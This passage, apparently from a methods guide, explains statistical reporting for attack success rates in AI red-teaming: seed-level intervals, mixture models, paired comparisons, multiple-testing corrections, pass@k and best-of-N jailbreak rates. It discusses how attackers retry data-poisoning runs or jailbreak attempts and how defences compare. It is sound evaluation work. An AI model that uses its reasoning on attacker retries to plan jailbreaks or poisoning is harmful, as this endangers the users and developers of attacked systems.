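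- **Reliability:** 3 of 5 seeds produced a working attack (60%, 95% Wilson interval 23% to 88%).
- **Strength:** the working attacks had a mean ASR of 84% (95% t-interval over three seeds, 69% to 99%).

The second interval is much wider than the pooled Wilson interval for the same three seeds (79% to 88%) because the team is generalising from only three seeds to other working seeds. The 84% is a usable-seed ASR, so the seed count has to appear next to it.

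These two statements are more useful than "51%, with an interval of 13% to 88%". The reader learns from them that a new run will probably either work well or hardly work at all, and that the main uncertainty is which of the two will happen. They also suggest running more seeds next rather than more prompts.

Readers can still recover an overall figure. Treating 84% and 1.5% as the known ASRs of working and failed seeds, the limits for the share of working seeds give

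0.231 × 84% + 0.769 × 1.5% = 20.5%

0.882 × 84% + 0.118 × 1.5% = 74.3%

This interval of about 21% to 74% is a little too narrow because the two ASRs are uncertain. But unlike the bootstrap interval, it would not collapse if all five seeds happened to work.

The two-part report depends on a clear gap between working and failed seeds. In the example, any threshold between 3% and 78% would sort the seeds the same way. If the rates had been 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, the count would depend almost entirely on the threshold, and the team would do better to list the rates and report a t-interval. In either case, the team should choose the threshold before seeing the results.

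### Resampling seeds and prompts together

All these seed-level methods keep the 100 prompts fixed. A team that also wants to generalise to new prompts can resample both seeds and prompts. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) developed this method, the Multi-Bootstrap, in *The MultiBERTs*, after training 25 copies of BERT with different seeds.

In the five-seed example, the team would arrange its 500 outcomes in a table with one column per seed and one row per prompt. It would draw five columns and, separately, 100 rows, both with replacement, and average the cells where they meet. Repeating this thousands of times gives the interval. Every drawn seed uses the same drawn prompts, so the procedure preserves the effect of an easy or difficult prompt on all the seeds.

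Resampling the prompts would hardly change the result here, because the choice of seeds contributes a standard error of about 20 points and the choice of prompts at most 2, which combine to √(20² + 2²) = 20.1 points. Resampling the prompts makes a large difference when the attack succeeds on the same 51 prompts under every seed. Resampling only the seeds then gives an interval of zero width, while resampling both gives roughly 41% to 61%.

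In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) applied two-way resampling to attack success rates. They tested whether a prompt format protects AI judges from manipulation. For each combination of task, model and format, they ran three attacking models with six seeds each and tested the best attack from each of the 18 searches on 60 new items. They resampled the searches and the items 10,000 times but kept the same three attacking models, so the intervals do not cover what other attacking models might achieve.

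The searches often found either a very strong attack or nothing. When GPT-5.4 graded maths answers in the ordinary format, the mean ASR was 28%, with a standard deviation of 36 points across searches. The format meant to protect against attacks raised the mean by 31.6 points, with an interval of 13.1 to 49.9. If all 1,080 trials per format had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 4 points instead of 18.

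They also compared the formats at the 75th percentile of the searches, which puts more weight on the strongest attacks. The difference there was 53.8 points, but its interval, 7.1 to 84.2, was twice as wide. With 18 searches, a percentile depends on only a few of them, and in two-peaked data it can jump from one peak to the other when a single search changes.

### Modelling the variation between seeds

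A *beta-binomial model* describes the seeds and the trials together. Each seed has its own true success rate, which comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The successes within a run then follow the usual binomial formula with that seed's rate. The distribution has two parameters, a and b:

average success rate = a ÷ (a + b)

intraclass correlation = 1 ÷ (a + b + 1)

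The model gives an interval for the average and can also predict the result of a new seed. It handles unequal numbers of trials well because it gives a seed with 1,000 trials more weight than one with ten, but not so much that the larger run dominates.

Matching the average of 51% and the correlation of 0.71 gives a = 0.21 and b = 0.20. When both parameters are below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with most seeds near 0% or 100%. The fit is poor, even though this shape seems to suit the example. The model puts about a third of all seeds above 90% and only 8% between 75% and 90%, where all three working seeds are.

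A mixture model would be a better choice. Each seed either works or fails, and its ASR then comes from a separate distribution for working or failed seeds. This models the same two parts as the two-part report. With a uniform prior on the share of seeds that work, three working seeds out of five give a 95% probability that the true share is between 22% and 88%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

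The mixture combines the uncertainty about both parts and can account for prompts that vary in difficulty. But five seeds are too few to check the shape of any of these distributions, so the result would depend heavily on the team's assumptions. With so little data, the two-part report is easier to check and loses very little. The full mixture model becomes worthwhile with perhaps 20 seeds or more, or when the team has data from similar attacks.

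### Comparing two attacks

Suppose the team runs a second attack, B, from the same five seeds:

| Seed | Attack A | Attack B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| 3 | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 5 | 3% | 1% | 2 points |
| Average | 51% | 45.2% | 5.8 points |

The two t-intervals, 51 ± 56 and 45 ± 51 points, overlap almost completely. But the large variation between seeds affects both attacks and mostly cancels out when the team subtracts one column from the other. The five differences have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so the t-interval for the average difference is 5.8 ± 5.6 points, which just excludes zero.

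Matching works only if a seed affects both attacks in a similar way. If B had the same five rates in a different order, with its two failures on seeds 1 and 2, the average difference would still be 5.8 points but the margin would be 98 points. The reason is that

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance

and the covariance is large and positive in the table but negative after the reordering.

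Sellam and colleagues therefore distinguish paired from unpaired designs. In a paired design, both methods start from the same trained model. In an unpaired design, they start from different models, so seed 1 of one method has no particular connection to seed 1 of the other, and the Multi-Bootstrap draws the two sets of seeds separately. Both methods can still be tested on the same prompts. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) uses five training seeds per experiment and resamples them separately for each method, while using the same resampled test questions for both.

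*Consensus Within, Competition Between* makes a matched comparison with more seeds. Three kinds of AI team guarded the same region, starting from the same 30 random positions. Intruders got past one kind in 32% of episodes and another in 15%. The average difference within seeds was 17 percentage points, with a t-interval of 9 to 24.

McNemar's test is a common choice when each seed gives one yes-or-no outcome per method. It uses only the pairs where the two outcomes differ, and it assumes that pairs are independent. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a study of robot control, has three pairs per seed, which may not be independent, so its p-values from this test may be too small. The study relies on resampling whole seeds instead.

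Two success rates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, so checking for overlap can't replace testing the difference. Suppose one attack succeeds in 50 of 100 independent trials and another in 64 of a separate 100. The 95% Wilson intervals are 40% to 60% and 54% to 73%, which overlap by more than 5 points, but a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.046. When two independent estimates have equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.92 of those standard errors apart, while a difference of 2.77 is already significant at the 5% level.

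Intervals that don't overlap can also mislead if they are too narrow or there are few seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* shows learning curves for two algorithms with the same true performance, each run with five seeds. The curves' 95% intervals hardly overlapped, a t-test gave a p-value of 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero.

### How many seeds are enough?

With very few seeds, some tests cannot produce a significant result whatever the data. Under the null hypothesis of a sign test, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. Three seeds give 2³ = 8 equally likely patterns of signs, and all three signs match in two of them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.

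*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) ran into this limit with three matched seeds. The differences were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, all in the same direction, but the exact p-value was 0.25 and the t-interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. The paper notes that such a wide interval is not evidence that the benefit is negligible either. Showing that would require the whole interval to lie within a range that the researchers had declared unimportant in advance.

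The smallest p-value the sign test can give is 0.0625 with five seeds and 0.031 with six, so it needs at least six seeds to get below 0.05. A t-test has no such minimum, but with so few seeds it relies on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed. For the comparison of attacks A and B above, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.045. The sign test gives 0.125, because the tie on seed 4 leaves it only four usable differences.

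Each additional comparison raises the number of seeds a team needs. A team that makes 20 comparisons between equally good attacks should expect one to be significant at the 5% level by chance. The *Holm correction* guards against this by requiring the smallest of m p-values to be at most 0.05 ÷ m, the next smallest at most 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

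*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) applies this correction to eight comparisons with seven matched seeds. For any comparison to pass, the smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.05 ÷ 8 = 0.00625, but seven seeds can't give a two-sided p-value below 2 ÷ 128 = 0.0156. None could have passed, even if one method had won on every seed. Nine seeds would have been enough. *GraphNetz* (2026), which compares neural networks, uses ten seeds and so can reach an uncorrected p-value of 0.002. It notes that five seeds would have given a corrected p-value of at least 0.375.

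Gros and Gleave examined 60 differences. If the format had no effect, about three of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance. Thirty excluded zero, and 29 of these showed the supposedly protective format making attacks more successful. They could therefore interpret their main result without a formal correction for multiple comparisons, but the single result in the other direction could easily be luck.

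A test that can reach significance may still be unlikely to do so. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a training method with four alternatives and, in one noisy setting, found no significant difference with five seeds. With 15 seeds, every comparison had a p-value below 0.002. In a simulation based on the original five seeds, the chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference was 33% with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15.

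The first few seeds seem to narrow the interval the most. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained several reinforcement learning methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each. On average, the margin of error was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it ranged from about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest. But on two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs had agreed by chance.

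A two-peaked attack needs more seeds than this average suggests. If the standard deviation between seeds stays at 45 points and 60% of seeds work, the intervals shrink as follows:

| Seeds | Margin for the average ASR | Wilson interval for the share that work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 points | 23% to 88% |
| 10 | 32 points | 31% to 83% |
| 20 | 21 points | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 13 points | 46% to 72% |

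Even with 20 seeds, the interval for the share of seeds on which the attack works is almost 40 percentage points wide. To show that an attack rarely fails, a team needs 35 seeds without a single failure just to put the upper limit for the failure rate below 10%. Few teams can do 35 training runs for one attack. A team limited to five can still learn whether an attack sometimes works, and roughly how well, but it can't estimate with any precision how often the attack will fail.

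## Does it matter that an attacker can try again with a new seed?

An attacker whose training run diverges can retry with new seeds until a run works. In the five-seed example, a sensible attacker would discard the results of seeds 4 and 5. On this view, the all-seed ASR of 51% understates the danger, and the usable-seed ASR of 84% is the figure that matters.

Many attackers can retry, but the 84% doesn't measure how many extra runs that takes. Their chance of success depends on how many runs they can make, so it needs a third estimand, the chance of success within k runs.

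### Success within k runs

Let c again be the share of seeds that work. If runs work or fail independently, all k runs fail with probability (1 − c)^k, so

chance that at least one of k runs works = 1 − (1 − c)^k

With c = 0.6, this chance is 60% for one run, 93.6% for three and 99% for five.

A working attack still fails on some prompts, so the expected ASR within three runs is 78.7%, the same as for a team that replaces its failed runs twice.

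The number of runs can also decide which attack is better. Take the earlier pair of attacks, in which A scores 95% on four seeds in ten and zero on the rest, while B scores 60% on every seed:

| Runs the attacker can afford | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 60% |
| 2 | 60.8% | 60% |
| 3 | 74.5% | 60% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 60% |
| No limit | 95% | 60% |

The first row is the all-seed ASR and the last is the usable-seed ASR. So reporting only the usable seeds amounts to assuming that the attacker can retry indefinitely without penalty.

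The formula also assumes that each new seed has an independent chance of success against the same target. Suppose an attack always works on half of all models and never on the other half. Its success rate on a randomly chosen model is 50%, but an attacker facing one of the resistant models gains nothing from retrying.

### The cost of a working attack

An attacker needs 1/c runs on average to get one that works. That is 1.67 runs in the example and 4 at the failure rate of Oskin's least reliable recipe, which produced two usable models out of eight.

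Failed runs can be cheaper than successful ones because some stop early. Researchers who compare optimisation programs have a standard way to allow for this. *COCO* (2016), a guide to measuring how such programs perform, adds up the work done in all runs, failed ones included, and divides by the number of successful runs. This estimates

expected cost = cost of a successful run + ((1 − c) ÷ c) × cost of a failed run

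because an attacker has (1 − c) ÷ c failures, on average, before the first success.

Suppose a full training run takes 10 hours and seed 4 diverged after 2 hours. The five runs took 42 hours and produced three working attacks, so each working attack took 14 hours on average. The formula gives the same result, since the two failed runs averaged 6 hours and 10 + (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 6 = 14. If a team published only its three working runs, each working attack would appear to take 10 hours.

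A second paper on the same benchmarking platform, also called *COCO* (2016), notes that restarts tend to raise a program's success rate but generally don't change how it compares with others, because the extra successes take longer. This holds only if the comparison includes the time taken. Being able to retry is therefore a reason to count failed runs, since nobody can calculate c or the time taken without them.

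Attacks that eventually succeed on a similar number of prompts can also differ in how many attempts they need. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two jailbreak methods with 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful prompts. Against an undefended Llama model, one method succeeded at least once on 95 prompts and the other on 89, but the first succeeded in about 50% of single attempts and the second in 11%. Across three models, the median number of attempts to the first success ranged from 1.5 to 1.8 for the first method and from 11 to 25 for the second.

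### Estimating it from recorded runs

If w of n recorded runs worked, an unbiased estimate of the chance of success within k runs is

1 − C(n − w, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k recorded runs in which every run failed. The formula dates from 2021 and is usually called pass@k.

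*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof that the estimator is unbiased. If someone picks k of the recorded runs without looking at the results, those runs are statistically equivalent to k new ones, so the chance that they include a success is the quantity being estimated. Averaging over every possible group of k runs leaves the expected value unchanged.

The five seeds form ten pairs, and only the pair of seeds 4 and 5 contains no working seed, so the estimated success rate for two runs is 90%. Every group of three includes at least one working seed, so the estimate for three runs is 100%.

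That 100% is too confident. "Unbiased" means only that the estimates average out to the true value over many repeated experiments. If c is really 0.6, about 68% of experiments with five seeds will give an estimate of 100% for three runs, and the others will give 90%, 60% or 0%. The average of these estimates is 93.6%, which is the true value.

A team could instead put its observed share of working seeds into 1 − (1 − c)^k. This happens to give 93.6% in the example, but it would average 87.6% over repeated experiments. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proves that this estimate is too low on average whenever k is more than 1. The curve flattens as c rises, so underestimating c lowers the result by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

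With five seeds, the uncertainty in c matters more than the choice between these estimates. The chance of success within k runs always rises with c, so the team can plug both ends of the Wilson interval for c (23% to 88%) into the formula to get an interval for that chance. For three runs, the interval is 54% to 99.8%. The average number of runs needed ranges from 1.1 to 4.3.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* shows that no unbiased estimator exists with fewer than k recorded runs, so a team with five seeds has to rely on a statistical model to estimate the ASR within 20 runs. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model for repeated jailbreak attempts, assuming that each prompt has its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. From 100 samples, it predicted the ASR within 1,000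 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

The average success rate does not determine what retrying achieves, because prompts can differ in their chance of success. Ten attempts per prompt will succeed on 89% of prompts if every prompt has a 20% chance per attempt, but on only 20% if a fifth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this when they varied a model's temperature. The ASR for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. More of the prompts had moved from almost no chance of success to a small one, which has little effect on the ASR for one attempt but a large effect over 49.

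### Knowing which run worked

Retrying only helps an attacker who can start new runs and recognise a successful one. Someone searching for a jailbreak can usually do both, because they can read the model's answers.

An attacker who poisons another company's training data often can't do either. The company trains the model, perhaps only once, with a seed the attacker doesn't choose. The attacker could try seeds on smaller models, but a seed that works there may not work in the company's run. The all-seed ASR of 51% is the right figure for this attacker. It is also right for someone who can train several models but can't test them, because choosing one at random is no better than training only one.

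Mistakes in recognising success add up over many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks. If a prompt only ever produces harmless answers, there is a 63% chance that the judge will count at least one success in 100 attempts.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each, without any jailbreak. Every request succeeded at least once under a rule that checked only for refusal phrases, compared with 50% under a stricter judge and about 42% in an informal check by hand. Some of the answers that the simple rule accepted were incoherent and would be no use to an attacker.

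### Scoring the chosen run on fresh trials

An attacker who can compare several runs will choose the one with the highest score, but that score is partly luck. If three seeds all have a true ASR of 84% and the attacker tests each on ten prompts, the best score will average about 93%, or about 87% with 100 prompts per seed. Either way, the chosen seed will average 84% on new prompts.

The effect was much larger in the text-to-video study by Cao and colleagues, where the success rate was 46.7% on the seed used for selection and 7.5% on held-out seeds. They explain the gap with the formula for success within k attempts. If each video has a 7.5% chance of success, a search that keeps the best of six candidates can appear to succeed up to 37% of the time, and one that keeps the best of 13 can appear to succeed up to 64% of the time.

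Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The first figure comes from 60 test cases and the second from 123. A baseline that involved no selection also fell, from 11.7% in the first measurement to 5.3% in the second, so the test cases or the seeds must account for some of the difference.

Whether 46.7% is misleading depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs only one harmful video can keep the one the search found, so a success rate for the whole search is appropriate as long as the report says how many videos the search took. An attacker who wants a prompt that works repeatedly should expect a success rate of 7.5%.

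Selecting the best version of an attack doesn't always inflate the ASR much. Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested attacks on a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions. They tried 24 changes to each of 510 attacks, kept the best version of each and tested it on five fresh calls, counting a success if at least three worked. The ASR was 3.9% during the search and 3.5% on the fresh calls. The gap was the same size before the search began (2.2% and 1.8%), so selection seems to have added almost nothing to it.

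This is probably because this model gave nearly the same decision each time. On the fresh calls, 488 of the 510 attacks never succeeded. In Cao and colleagues' study, by contrast, the outcome changed between two seeds for 32% of the test cases, so the search had many lucky results to choose from. Even so, one of Wu and Lim's attacks worked on all five fresh calls at one stage of the search and on only two of five at the next.

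### Rates with different numbers of attempts

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore object to comparing a method that had 392 attempts per prompt with one that had a single attempt. The second method had produced 500 candidate prompts during its search, but the experimenters tested only the last. Testing 392 of those candidates would have been fairer.

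Repeated attempts can also succeed without a jailbreak. An earlier study gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per prompt and compared them with a baseline of one attempt at the unmodified prompt. On one Llama 2 model, the best method scored 88%, most scored below 60%, and the baseline scored 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified prompt 50 times at a high temperature, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. They used a different judge, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but most of the advantage over the baseline could have come from having more attempts.

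Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack scored 64% with up to 25 answers per request, while another scored 32% with one. When both had at most five answers, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. The first attack was also cut from five starting points to one, so having fewer answers may not explain its whole decline.

The second attack's improvement is smaller than the simple formula predicts. If every request had a 32% chance of success per answer, five answers would give an 85% chance of at least one success. The observed 66% suggests that some requests were much harder than others, though the 32% and 66% are both imprecise because they come from only 50 requests.

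Which defence looks better can depend on whether success is measured per attempt or over many attempts. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, which made 100 attempts on each of 100 prompts, one defence stopped 99.8% of attempts and another stopped 95.6%. The first let through 23 of the 10,000 attempts, spread over 12 prompts, while the second let through 444, concentrated on 10 prompts. The rates per attempt might suggest that the first defence is about 20 times safer, but it clearly isn't against an attacker with 100 attempts per prompt. The difference of two prompts is too small to show which defence is better against such an attacker.

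All these calculations require attempts that differ. Zhang and colleagues found that in their first version, one attack had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the 100 attempts were nearly identical. They raised the temperature and ran everything again. To detect this problem, they divide the number of distinct answers to each prompt by the number of attempts, which should give a figure close to 1. A low figure does not always indicate a problem, since some defences return the same refusal every time.

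Attempts must also be independent. When an attack adapts over several rounds, each round depends on the previous ones, so Dinu and Zeba count the whole attack as one trial with its own budget.

### Intervals for best-of-many rates

Ordinary bootstrap intervals can be badly wrong for the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested a bootstrap that resampled the 100 prompts, then redrew 100 attempts for each prompt using that prompt's observed success rate. In their simulated data, every attempt had a 1% chance of success, so the true chance of at least one success in 100 attempts was 63.4%. The 95% interval contained that value in only 4% of the simulated datasets.

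The second step causes the problem because a prompt with one success in 100 attempts will lose that success in 37% of the redraws, but a prompt with no successes can never gain one. In this simulation, the resampled rates would centre on about 47%, far below the true 63.4%. The lower end of the interval was never above the true rate, so Zhang and colleagues use it as a cautious lower bound.

A simpler interval avoids the bias. Each prompt gives one yes-or-no result for its 100 attempts, so the team can put the number of prompts with at least one success into the Wilson formula. For 63 prompts out of 100, the interval is 53% to 72%. To estimate the rate within fewer attempts than it recorded, the team can calculate the unbiased estimate for each prompt and resample whole prompts, without resampling the attempts within them.

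Best-of-many rates are especially noisy when successes are rare. Zhang and colleagues repeated one test with a new seed and on different hardware. The success rate per attempt hardly changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the number of prompts with at least one success fell from 15 to 8. Each run had only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, and the number of prompts depended largely on how those successes happened to be spread across prompts.
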